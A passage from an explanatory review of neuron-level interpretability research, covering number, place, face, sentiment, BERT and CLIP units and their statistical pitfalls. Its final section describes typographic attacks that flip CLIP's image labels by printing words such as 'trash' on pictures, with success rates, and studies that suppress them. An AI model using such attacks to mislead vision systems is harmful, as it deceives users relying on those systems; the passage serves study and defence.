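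Number-selective units can appear without training on objects. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet and still found number tuning. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights but keeps the values that training produced. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, instead drew new random weights for a network of the 2019 design. With the 2019 images and test, 12.8% of its units were number-selective, more than in the trained network, and their tuning curves looked much like those of the trained units.

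The two groups interpreted this in opposite ways. KAIST, Jang and Kim's university, summarises their full paper, *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), as evidence that innate cognitive functions can emerge from the wiring of a layered network without learning. Zhang and Wu took the untrained units as a sign that the test was faulty.

### How selection can turn noise into tuning

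A search through thousands of units can find some that look selective by chance. If a layer has 10,000 units and none has a real preference for any number, about 100 will still pass a test for selectivity at the 1% level. A network responds identically each time it is given the same picture, so the noise comes from variation between pictures. For example, the 21 pictures of eight dots may happen to activate a unit more than the 21 pictures of ten dots.

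Plotting those 100 units with the same pictures used to select them makes them look tuned to number. Suppose a unit's responses vary from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 1. Its average over 21 pictures then has a standard error of 0.22. The test selects the units whose 16 averages happen to differ most, and the highest average in such a unit is typically about 0.6 above the overall mean. If we call the number with the highest average the unit's preferred number, line up all 100 units by their preferred numbers and average their responses, we get a sharp peak with a flat line on both sides. Rescaling the curve to run from 0 to 1 makes it look even cleaner. The peak would disappear with new pictures, because the units aren't tuned to number.

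Researchers call this double dipping, and they can avoid it by selecting units with one set of pictures and measuring their tuning with another. That removes the false peak but doesn't show how many of the units passed by luck. To find out, researchers can shuffle each unit's responses among the pictures and repeat the whole search, as Cao and colleagues did for neurons in the amygdala and Pospisil and colleagues did with their model of curvature. In the curvature study, 99% of the units had a correlation above 0.07 before shuffling, and 99% had one below 0.07 afterward.

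Another remedy is to correct the threshold for the number of tests. Dividing 1% by 10,000 tests gives a threshold of one in a million, and the chance of any false positive among the 10,000 units is then at most 1%. However, weak but real preferences will often fail to meet this stricter threshold.

Chance explains little of the number result. About 1% of the 37,632 units, or 376, would pass by luck, but 3,601 passed. Nasr and colleagues drew the tuning curves from the same images they had used to select the units, which exaggerates the peaks. But noise that is independent from one number to the next would leave the curves flat on either side of the peak. These curves sloped gradually, so the units were responding to something that changes steadily with the number of dots.

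### More dots, and real objects

Zhang and Wu thought that 336 images were too few for so many units, so they repeated the test on the object-trained network with more images for each combination of number and set.

| Images per combination | Images in total | Selective units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 336 | 9.6% |
| 20 | 960 | about 2% |
| 80 | 3,840 | 0% |

The share also fell steeply in the untrained network. Zhang and Wu concluded that the number units had been a product of the small sample. But the share of false positives should level off near 1% rather than disappear, because a unit that isn't selective for anything has about a 1% chance of passing the test however many images are used.

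A better explanation is that a unit counts as selective only if its responses show no significant difference between the three sets, and an experiment with few images can easily miss a real difference. Suppose a unit's average response differs between two of the sets by a fifth of a standard deviation. With 7 images per combination, each set has 112 images and the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, so the unit will usually pass. With 80 images per combination, the difference is about 5 standard errors and the unit will almost certainly fail. The drop to zero therefore suggests that units that responded to number also responded, at least slightly, to the size, spacing or shape of the dots, but it doesn't show that they had no tuning to number.

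Units can meet this strict standard. When Zhang and Wu trained a network to classify the number of dots, about 60% of its units passed even with 100 images per combination. But the network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2% when the dots varied 50% more in size than in training. It remained accurate for up to four dots and got worse for larger numbers.

*CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (Brandes, Groot and Alhama, 2025) replaced the dots with everyday objects, such as bottles and doughnuts, and tested with 16,000 images. In a network trained to recognise the objects, 0.39% of units were selective, all for small numbers. In a network trained to classify number, only 0.05% were. Both shares are below the 1% that would pass the test by chance if units didn't respond to number, so most units probably failed because they also responded to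 differences between the sets of images. The number-trained network still classified number quite well with almost no units that passed the test. Its average F1 score was 0.57, compared with about 0.06 for guessing among 16 numbers.

A 2024 experiment by Chapalain, Thirion and Eger, described by Brandes and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence against the original number units. Units selected with dot images identified the number of objects in realistic images no better than chance. An object-trained network's estimates of number even improved when these units were left out. The units respond to something real in pictures of dots, but that is a poor reason to call them number detectors.

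Training also matters more for realistic images. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* reports that groups of units represented number differently in trained and untrained versions of AlexNet, and suggests that training helps by teaching the network to separate objects from the background. Similar doubts apply to number neurons in monkeys that have had no number training. The review *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* argues that these neurons' responses may reflect a simpler code, in which a neuron's activity just rises or falls with the number of items.

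### Place-like units

Rats have place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot; head-direction cells, which fire when it faces a particular way; and border cells, which fire when it is near a wall. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love searched for similar units in networks designed for object recognition, not navigation. They collected views of a virtual laboratory from 289 locations, in 24 directions at each, and applied criteria from earlier studies of spatial cells to the networks' responses.

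Many units met the criteria for one or more of these cell types, and untrained networks contained such units too. A linear decoder, which estimates a quantity from a weighted sum of the units' activity, could also estimate location, direction and distance to the nearest wall from new views. When the researchers excluded the units with the strongest spatial tuning and refitted the decoder, its errors hardly increased, and they were similar when the same number of units was excluded at random. Excluding the units to which the decoder had given the most weight increased the errors more, but some spatial information remained.

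Luo and colleagues concluded that spatial cell types may be inevitable in any complex system and unnecessary for representing space. The journal's reviewers thought this conclusion was too strong. One suspected that the units were using distinctive features of the virtual room's walls, and noted that the spatial cells of rodents keep working in the dark. Another noted that the activity of most units also depended on direction, so a "border" unit might be responding to the view of a wall from a particular angle. Many border cells in the brain have no preferred direction. This reviewer also cited experiments that had changed the activity of spatial cells, and the network results do not account for those experiments.

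Luo and colleagues replied that they were offering a null hypothesis for claims about special cell types, not a model of the brain. Read that way, the result is useful because it shows that a unit can meet the usual criteria just by processing what is in view. But to apply it to rats, researchers would have to show that real place cells are no better tuned than the network units, and the study did not make that comparison. Its removal experiment, like the analysis of tree cells in monkeys, removed units only from a decoder, and the networks themselves performed no navigation task that the removal could have impaired.

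### Face units and the case for innateness

The best evidence that random networks can contain truly selective units comes from a study of faces. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and showed it 200 greyscale pictures from each of six categories: faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to each other category, at the 0.1% significance level. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 units out of 43,264 met this criterion.

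The researchers did not correct for the number of tests, but chance cannot explain 250 selective units. Only about 22 would pass even a single comparison in the right direction by chance, and a unit had to pass several. But passing is weak evidence that a unit is a good detector, because with 200 pictures per category, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation is enough. A unit with that difference would respond more strongly to a random face than to a random picture from the other category only 59% of the time. Many units must have done better, because the average selectivity of the 250 was comparable to that of face neurons in monkeys.

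To avoid selecting and testing units on the same pictures, Baek and colleagues set aside 60 pictures per category. The selected units still responded more to new faces than to other objects, including faces from three other collections, one of them computer-generated. They responded no more strongly to scrambled faces than to non-faces, so isolated eyes or mouths are unlikely to explain their selectivity. The shuffling control was weaker because it shuffled the responses of units that had already been selected, which doesn't show how many units a search of shuffled data would find.

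A classifier using only face-selective units detected faces almost as well as one using the whole layer, but so did a classifier using units selective for the other categories. As with the spatial units, the information was also present outside the most selective units.

The selectivity is therefore real, but it may be for a simple layout rather than for faces. Baek and colleagues tested the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found selective units for only 39, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Classes whose pictures produced similar activity in the network tended to have more selective units (correlation 0.59). Among tens of thousands of random units, some will by chance match a shape that looks much the same in every picture. This resembles the visual-feature explanation of monkeys' face cells, except that here the network has learned nothing.

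Baek and colleagues suggest that random wiring could make a young brain roughly sensitive to faces, and that experience then refines this sensitivity. Their networks behaved this way. After training with a labelled face category, the networks had fewer face-selective units, but these units were more selective and face detection improved. After training on pictures with almost no faces, the units were less selective and detection was worse. Similarly, infant monkeys have neurons broadly tuned to faces, but monkeys raised without seeing faces do not develop normal face areas.

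Face-selective units in untrained networks make innate face selectivity plausible, but they don't show that it arises from random wiring in real brains. Genes may specify the connections in a newborn's visual system in detail, in which case the selectivity would be innate but would not come from random wiring. Random wiring also doesn't explain why face patches appear in the same regions in different animals. Baek and colleagues think genes probably determine this.

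## A sentiment neuron, and a neuron whose meaning changed with the text

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reported that a network trained without sentiment labels had a unit that responds to praise in reviews. Praise can be worded in many ways, so this unit cannot be matching a simple layout, as the face units in untrained networks may be. The network read Amazon product reviews one byte (roughly one character) at a time and learned to predict the next one. It was recurrent, meaning its 4,096 units held a running summary of the text so far and updated it with every character. Training on 82 million reviews took a month.

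### How sparse regression singled out one unit

To see what the network had learned, the researchers ran it to the end of a review and used the final activity of its units, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, as a description of the review. They then trained a logistic regression on labelled reviews. This simple classifier multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds up the results and calls the review positive if the total is above a threshold. Training minimised

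classification error + λ × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*₄₀₉₆|),

where each *w* is a weight and λ sets how heavily the weights count. Statisticians call the second term an L1 penalty, and it pushes most weights to exactly zero.

Suppose unit A's activity is 2 higher for positive reviews than for negative ones, unit B's is 1 higher, and the classifier's weighted total must differ by 2. Giving A a weight of 1 and ignoring B produces an L1 penalty of 1, while giving A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.4 produces a penalty of 1.2. The L1 penalty therefore favours using A alone. (A penalty on the squares of the weights would favour the mixture, for which it would be 0.8 instead of 1.) A unit with a weight of zero may still carry information about sentiment, because another unit may provide the same difference with a smaller weight.

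OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and that one of them predicted sentiment well by itself. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for the full layer. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that one unit held almost all the network's information about sentiment. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* applies a similar method to large language models, limiting a classifier to *k* neurons, or to a single neuron when *k* = 1.

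According to OpenAI, the sentiment neuron's value changes sharply as the network reads words such as "best" and "horrendous", and often again at the end of a sentence. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value drops after "lost" and again at the end, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

The researchers also fixed the unit's value at 1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. At 1, the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1, "A waste of time and money." The negative reviews sometimes contained favourable sentences, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Radford and colleagues printed only a handful of samples for each setting. They did not report how often the reviews had the intended sentiment, or what effect fixing other units would have.

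### What remained without the unit

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, retrained the classifier with and without the sentiment neuron. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on four sets of reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
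| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Without the neuron, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on three datasets and rose very slightly on the fourth. The neuron alone came within a point of the full layer's accuracy on IMDB, the dataset on which OpenAI's researchers had reported the neuron's accuracy. On the other three datasets, which contain much shorter texts, it was about three points less accurate than the full layer.

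Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each using 100 units picked at random. Most of them beat the sentiment neuron, though only about 2% of such groups would include it. So other units in the layer also carry a good deal of information about sentiment, as the example with units A and B suggests. The sentiment neuron may still be unusual, because the test compared one unit with a hundred. Many units were poor predictors by themselves, though some rivalled the sentiment neuron. When Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own network of the same kind, it too developed one strongly predictive unit, but with positive and negative reversed.

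These experiments removed the neuron only from the classifier, after the network had read each review with the neuron active. Units in a recurrent network influence one another at every step, so other units may have copied the neuron's signal by the end of the review. It remains unknown whether the network could track sentiment with the neuron switched off throughout the review.

The two researchers then added a word to the end of each test review. Adding "Wonderful" reduced accuracy on the Stanford data from 91.8% to 52.2%, and adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.2%. One extra word hardly affected accuracy on the long IMDB reviews, but ten extra words reduced it to 50.3% or 53.2%, close to guessing. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole review instead of its final value stayed at about 90% or above on the IMDB reviews. This test used the full layer, so it doesn't directly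 measure the sentiment neuron. But the neuron has an unusually large weight in the classifier and jumps at such words, so its final value probably reflects the last few words more than the review's overall verdict.

Within reviews, the neuron usually responds when the sentiment is positive (a hit rate of at least 85%), and the sentiment is usually positive when it responds (a precision of at least 87%). These minimums follow from its 92.3% accuracy on the IMDB reviews, half of which are positive. We know much less about what else would activate it, because the test texts were all opinions, with no recipes or news reports. The generated reviews are good evidence that the network uses the neuron's response, although nobody has measured how strong or specific the effect is.

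### One neuron, several meanings

The sentiment neuron was at least tested on four sets of reviews. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, showed that labelling a neuron from a single dataset can mislead researchers. The team fed sentences from four datasets to BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018. They recorded the activity of the 768 units in its final layer at a marker that stands for the whole sentence, then looked at the ten sentences that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221, the published examples were as follows.

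| Dataset | Size | Strongest sentences for neuron 221 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quora Question Pairs | 164,246 questions from a question-and-answer site | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| QNLI | 58,645 passages from Wikipedia | Events introduced by a date |
| Toronto BookCorpus | 198,085 sentences from online novels | A character taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |
| Wikipedia | 203,736 random extracts | No example given |

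A researcher who had used only the Quora questions could reasonably have called this a neuron for song meanings.

To find out how common this is, the team looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. A pattern could be anything the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or their length. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a randomly chosen neuron, some contained those that most strongly activated a random direction, and others contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether the sentences were random.

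| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators counted as agreeing if both found some pattern, even if they found different ones. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly still clearly had more in common than random ones. The patterns also changed with the dataset, and the team counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. That average probably comes from only a few neurons, since the 25 sets are spread over four datasets.

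In a blind comparison, random directions did as well as neurons. This supports what Szegedy and colleagues had claimed about image networks without a blind comparison. But the final layer of BERT is part of the residual stream, where the theory of Yamins and Nayebi predicts no special axes anyway.

### Where the illusion comes from

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow slice of English. For example, a unit might respond equally to any sentence about water. If 200 of 10,000 sentences from recipes mention water, and all 200 are about boiling it, the unit's ten strongest sentences will be about boiling water, and the label "boiling water" will have a hit rate and a precision of 100% on this dataset. More recipes would not reveal the mistake, but adding 10,000 sentences of shipping news, 600 of them about the sea, and 10,000 sentences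 from novels, 200 of them about rain, would. The unit would then respond to 1,000 sentences, only 200 of them about boiling water, so the label's precision would fall to 20%.

In BERT, sentences from the four datasets formed separate clusters, and a simple classifier could usually tell which dataset a sentence came from. The ranges of a neuron's ten strongest responses in two datasets overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the rest, all ten sentences from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. The sentences that activate a neuron most in one dataset can therefore activate it quite weakly compared with those in another.

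But no broad concept like water seems to connect song meanings, dates and coat pockets. The researchers' explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. In the same way, the ten easternmost addresses may all be at a harbour in one town and on a university campus in another, although "east" means neither. Consistent with this explanation, the sentences furthest along a direction looked more like close neighbours in BERT's space when annotators had found a pattern in them than when they had not.

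The annotators were another source of error. One found an average of 1.6 patterns per set of sentences and another only 0.56, so some patterns probably depended on who was judging.

Some associations between neurons and words held across datasets. The team sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activity and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23–30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. About 1.6% showed the same trend in all four datasets, a small share but roughly 25 times what unrelated datasets would produce. The words with the most consistent trends were mostly common ones such as "can" and "is", so the stable trends may have more to do with grammar or style than with topics.

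The remedy is to test a unit's label on datasets other than the one used to assign it. The sentiment neuron passes a mild version of this test, with an accuracy of 85–91% on four sets of reviews.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measured how far the problem extends to OpenCoder-1.5B, a more recent model that writes computer code. For each of 188 elements of the Python language, such as the "for" loop, Wilam generated hundreds of prompts that contained the element and hundreds in which the same word appeared in another role, for example in a comment. The difference in a neuron's average activity between the two sets, divided by its usual variation, measures how strongly it responds to the element. These measurements hardly changed with new prompts that had the same mix of surrounding code, but changed more than twice as much when the mix was different. On Wilam's figures, the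 typical correlation-like similarity between the measurements was 0.986 with new prompts and would be around 0.92 with a new mix, so the choice of text matters here but does not overturn the result.

A neuron that responds to "for" in Python loops may still mostly ignore the word in comprehensions, which are compact instructions for building lists. Wilam compared the 5% of neurons that responded most to each use and found that the two groups shared only about a quarter of their members, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Someone who tested only loops could therefore easily give a neuron the overly broad label "for".

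### Concept neurons in current language models

Many recent studies look for concept neurons in large language models and then change their activity. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, used 60 short statements from a personality questionnaire, each of which belongs to one of five traits, such as extraversion. They ranked the statements by each unit's activity. At each statement about a given trait, they calculated precision, the fraction of statements up to that point that were about the trait. The unit's score for the trait, called average precision, was the mean of these values. If a trait had three statements and they ranked first, second and fifth, the score would be (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5)/3 ≈ 0.87.

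Average precision is close to the area under the precision-recall curve, one of the few scores that passed the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues. The weakness is in the data, because with 60 statements and a very large number of units, some units will rank the statements well by luck. The experiments also changed the top 30% of units, but there is a top 30% even if the best units rank the statements poorly.

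The researchers asked the model to name the trait a statement described. They then raised the units selective for a different trait to near the top of their range and lowered those for the correct trait. When they did this in one middle layer, a classifier trained on that layer's activity switched to the intended trait more than 80% of the time for some traits, but the model's own answer almost never switched. Changing 30% of the units throughout the network shifted the model's answers up to about half the time, but often to an unintended trait, especially extraversion. The model answered only with one-word labels, so the experiment does not show whether the units affect how it writes in general.

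The success with the classifier is unsurprising, because the classifier reads the layer that the researchers altered. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) has a similar limitation, because its emotion score came from the model's internal activity rather than its text. Switching off two to four top-ranked neurons in each layer sharply lowered that score, and switching off up to 128 lowered it only slightly more.

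Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested 17 language models and found that fixing the activity of the most selective single neurons made the text worse without making it about their concepts. Adding a direction worked much better. For example, a direction for Paris turned a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower and left it fluent.

Their neurons were also less selective than they first appeared. In one representative model, activity with and without the concept differed by about six standard deviations on the examples used to choose the neurons, but only about two on new examples. If the activity follows a bell curve, this drop lowers the area under the ROC curve from almost 1 to about 0.92. A few real concepts scored lower than made-up ones.

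The neurons that respond most selectively to a concept may not be the ones that most influence the model's output. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English, removed them and measured how much worse the models predicted text in each language. When they ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's errors, removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons clearly harmed English more in only five. When they ranked neurons by how much more strongly they fired for one language than the other, the effect was clear for each language in seven of the nine models tested. The two rankings can differ because a neuron's response depends on its incoming connections, while its influence depends on its outgoing ones. *NEAT* (2025) selects neurons by how much removing them changes the probability of words related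 to the concept, rather than by how strongly they fire.

Removing selective neurons can improve a model's accuracy. In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected the 1% of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B whose activity was most concentrated on particular emotions. Setting these neurons to zero raised the model's accuracy for five of six emotions, by 1 to 8 percentage points, and lowered it only for surprise. The researchers suspect that other neurons compensated. They then designed a gentler method that weakened a different, larger group of neurons, and accuracy fell for all six emotions. This is weak evidence, because they tuned the method on a separate set of examples, strengthening it whenever accuracy failed to fall. In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of masking such neurons depends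 on how many are masked and in which layers.

In other experiments, what neurons detected more closely matched what they influenced. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process speech, switching off neurons selective for one emotion mainly harmed recognition of that emotion. In the code model, for 14 of the 16 Python elements that Wilam could test, switching off the neurons most responsive to the element hurt prediction of the next symbol more than switching off random neurons did. Changing a single neuron can also be enough to change what a model writes, if the model's design favours selective units. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes models in which only a limited number of units can be active at once. Increasing the activity of one neuron associated with work made such a model write much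 more about work.

Researchers now mostly study sentiment as a direction in a model's activity. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that one direction captures most of the distinction between positive and negative across a range of models and tasks, and that changing activity along it affects the models' behavior. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) tested a similar direction in three language models by removing it. Accuracy at judging sentiment fell by 37.2 percentage points in the most affected model, while removing random directions of the same size never lowered any model's accuracy by more than 0.88 points.

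## Multimodal neurons in CLIP

The face neuron of 2012 responded to pictures and the sentiment neuron of 2017 to text, but the Halle Berry cell in a patient's brain fired to photographs of the actress, a drawing of her and her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported artificial units with the same kind of invariance in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions.

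CLIP learned from 400 million images and their accompanying text, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. The two lists have the same length, so CLIP can compare them. If **u** is the list for an image and **v** the list for a text, the match between them is

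similarity = **u** · **v** / (|**u**| |**v**|),

which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training raises the similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs. To sort pictures into cats and dogs, a user writes "A photo of a cat" and "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the text with the higher similarity. It needs no further training for this.

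Goh and colleagues studied CLIP's image network, so when they report that a unit responds to the word "spider", they mean a picture of the written word. They examined the last convolutional layer in four versions of CLIP and concentrated on the mid-sized RN50x4, which has about 2,560 units in that layer.

### The Spider-Man unit

Unit 244 responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comics and drawings of the character, and to the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues contrast it with a GoogLeNet unit that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

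The evidence for unit 244 consists of the dataset images that excited it most, the English words that excited it most when drawn as pictures, and images generated to excite it. Ordinary activation maximisation works badly for a unit with several facets, because the generated image tends to show only one of them or a jumble. The researchers therefore steered the process towards a theme, such as faces, text or logos. They trained a simple classifier to tell images of the theme from other images, using the activity of an early layer, and then searched for the image *x* that maximised

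*f*(*g*(*x*)) + **w** · (*g*(*x*) ⊙ ∇*f*(*g*(*x*))).

Here *g*(*x*) is the early layer's activity, *f*(*g*(*x*)) is the unit's activity and **w** holds the classifier's weights. The gradient ∇*f* measures how much the unit's activity would change with each number in the early layer, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The second term therefore mainly favours features of the theme that also affect the unit's activity.

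This method shows what a unit's preferred face or logo looks like. Because the researcher asked for a face, the image can't show that the unit prefers faces to other things, but whose face appears is useful evidence.

"Spider-Man" is also too narrow a label for unit 244, which responds to real spiders and to heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's announcement of the research, describes a "remarkable resemblance" to the Halle Berry cell, but that cell seems to have been more selective. It did not respond to someone else in her Catwoman costume.

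All this evidence comes from stimuli that strongly activate the unit. Goh and colleagues did not report how many pictures of Spider-Man leave the unit inactive, or what share of its responses are to other things.

### Sampling the whole range of activity

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examines a unit for Donald Trump more thoroughly. The researchers divided the unit's range of activity, from most negative to most positive, into equal steps. They then searched images like those CLIP was trained on until they had a fixed number for each step, which took millions of images for the most extreme steps. A person who could not see the unit's activity sorted about 650 of these images into categories.

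Over 90% of the images that raised the unit's activity more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. Such values would practically never occur in a bell curve, but the activity of these units has much thicker tails. The related images include pictures of him, "Make America Great Again" hats and the words "The Wall". Images that produced weaker activity are more mixed, and include people who worked closely with Trump, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

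Images of video games, rainbow flags, Martin Luther King Jr. and musicians such as Eminem produced the most negative activity. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the researchers tested 20 more from an image search, and these also produced negative activity. This pattern is some evidence of how the unit weighs its inputs, but it probably matters little for the model's answers, because the layer's ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero before passing them on.

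Taking equal numbers of images from each step shows what a unit responds to at every level, but it hides how common each level is. Most images produce activity near zero, and strong responses are very rare. The invented figures below, for a million images of which 7,040 show the concept, illustrate how this sampling can affect how well a unit seems to detect a concept.

| Activity | Images | Images with the concept | Share with the concept | Expected in a sample of 200 |
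| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 30 standard deviations | 100 | 90 | 90% | 180 |
| 10 to 30 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 40 |
| Below 10 | 989,900 | 4,950 | 0.5% | 1 |

As with the Monarch unit, this unit looks like a nearly perfect detector in the top row, but that row holds just 1.3% of the images with the concept. Another 70% are in the bottom row, where a sample of 200 images would include about one with the concept. Goh and colleagues likewise say their own charts show "a neuron's precision, but not recall".

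Starting from the concept is a better way to check whether the unit misses examples of it. The researchers searched the internet for pictures of each of 11 people giving a speech at a microphone, and the unit's median response was highest for Trump. Because they kept only pictures with a clear view of the face, the result doesn't show how the unit responds to Trump in a crowd or from behind.

A unit called the East Africa neuron shows that a unit's strongest responses can suggest the wrong label. Among more than 400 labelled images, the strongest responses were to flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium responses, which are far more common, were mostly to people of African descent. Someone who saw only the images with the strongest responses would conclude that the unit detects national symbols, and would miss what it responds to most often. The unit's name is also doubtful,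 because the country name that excites it most is Ghana, which is in West Africa.

### How many units fit the description

Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 units from the layer. They judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic with recognisable parts, and could not make sense of the other 6%. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable units in the layer could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

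Some interpretable units in the layer, such as those for watermarks and for words that end in "-ing", are not multimodal. According to Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021), Goh said that a majority of CLIP's units show evidence of responding across different forms, but the paper gives no count. It does estimate the share of units for geographic regions. In RN50x4, the five words that most excited each of 64 units (2.5%) were all place names or similar words, and the researchers put the full share at about 4%, or up to 8% on a looser definition.

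CLIP has no dedicated unit for most of the people it recognises, and represents them with combinations of units instead. Trump was the only person with a unit in every version the researchers examined. They found no unit for Jennifer Aniston, but they found one for the television series *Friends* that responds to her. They also could not find a unit for San Francisco, although OpenAI reports that CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows the city, and sometimes even which neighbourhood.

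Even when a concept has a unit, the unit may respond to less than its label suggests. The unit for the United States generally doesn't respond to the names of American cities, which instead excite units for smaller regions such as the West Coast. Other units respond to more than their labels suggest, such as a "Middle East" unit that is associated with terrorism and an "immigration" unit that responds to Latin America.

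Some units combine meanings that are connected only by spelling. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call such units "conjoined" and suggest that CLIP may have confused the written words early in training. They also suggest that the combinations may be coincidental, since each concept has so many facets that some pairs will overlap by chance. Spider-Man and spiders are also linked partly by a word, though the character's costume and story refer to spiders too.

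The researchers selected the published examples rather than sampling them at random. They grouped striking units into families by hand, and they say they "cherry picked" the texts printed for the emotion units from a larger set. Single units seemed to them easier to interpret than random directions, but they did not report a blind comparison like the one on BERT, where random directions did as well as neurons.

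### An apple labelled "iPod"

If units respond to written words, writing might change CLIP's answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* recounts that CLIP identified an apple as an iPod when the apple had a handwritten note that read "iPod". Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack. To measure how often it works, they printed a word at the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, covering 7–8% of each picture. They counted an attack as a success if it changed CLIP's answer to the intended class.

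| Word on the picture | Intended answer | How the researchers found the word | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| trash | waste container | from a unit's responses | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | by trying out class names | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | from a unit's responses | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | from a unit's responses | 36.4% |

The model's answer depends on writing in the picture. It also depends, at least loosely, on what the writing means, since the words "trash" and "meow" produce classes with other names.

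The attacks show much less about any one unit. OpenAI says that dollar signs make CLIP mistake a dog for a piggy bank by "forcing the finance neuron to fire", but adding them to the picture changes the activity of many units at once. To test the finance unit, researchers would have to leave the dollar signs in place, switch the unit off and see whether CLIP recognises the dog again. Goh and colleagues did not report such a test. A successful attack also does not require multimodal units, although they state that it does. A network with one unit for pictures of piggy banks and another for dollar signs would make the same mistake if both units raised the score for "piggy bank". The success of "shark", which the researchers found without looking at any unit, is consistent with either kind of network.

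Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced the effect by changing the network instead of the picture. They used versions of CLIP built as vision transformers, in which components called attention heads gather information from different parts of the image. They measured how much of each head's attention fell on written text. Starting with the heads that attended to text most, they switched off each head whose removal made the model more accurate on attacked pictures, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1%. Switching off at most 10.1% of the heads improved accuracy on attacked pictures from 100 ImageNet classes by up to 22%. Forcing the same heads to attend more to the picture and less to the model's running summary of it made the attacks more effective.

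*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns separate features for each attention head. Some heads had mostly features for objects, such as Siamese cats. Others had mostly features for writing, and the top images for each of these features looked different but contained similar words, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". Turning the writing heads' attention away from the image improved accuracy under typographic attack by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1%.

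In these models, reading depends on a modest number of heads that do little else, and information about words is partly separate from information about objects before it reaches the output. Multimodal units could still exist and combine the two. The results may not apply to the version of CLIP with the Spider-Man unit, which has a different design and only one attention layer, at the end.

### What a unit contributes to the answer

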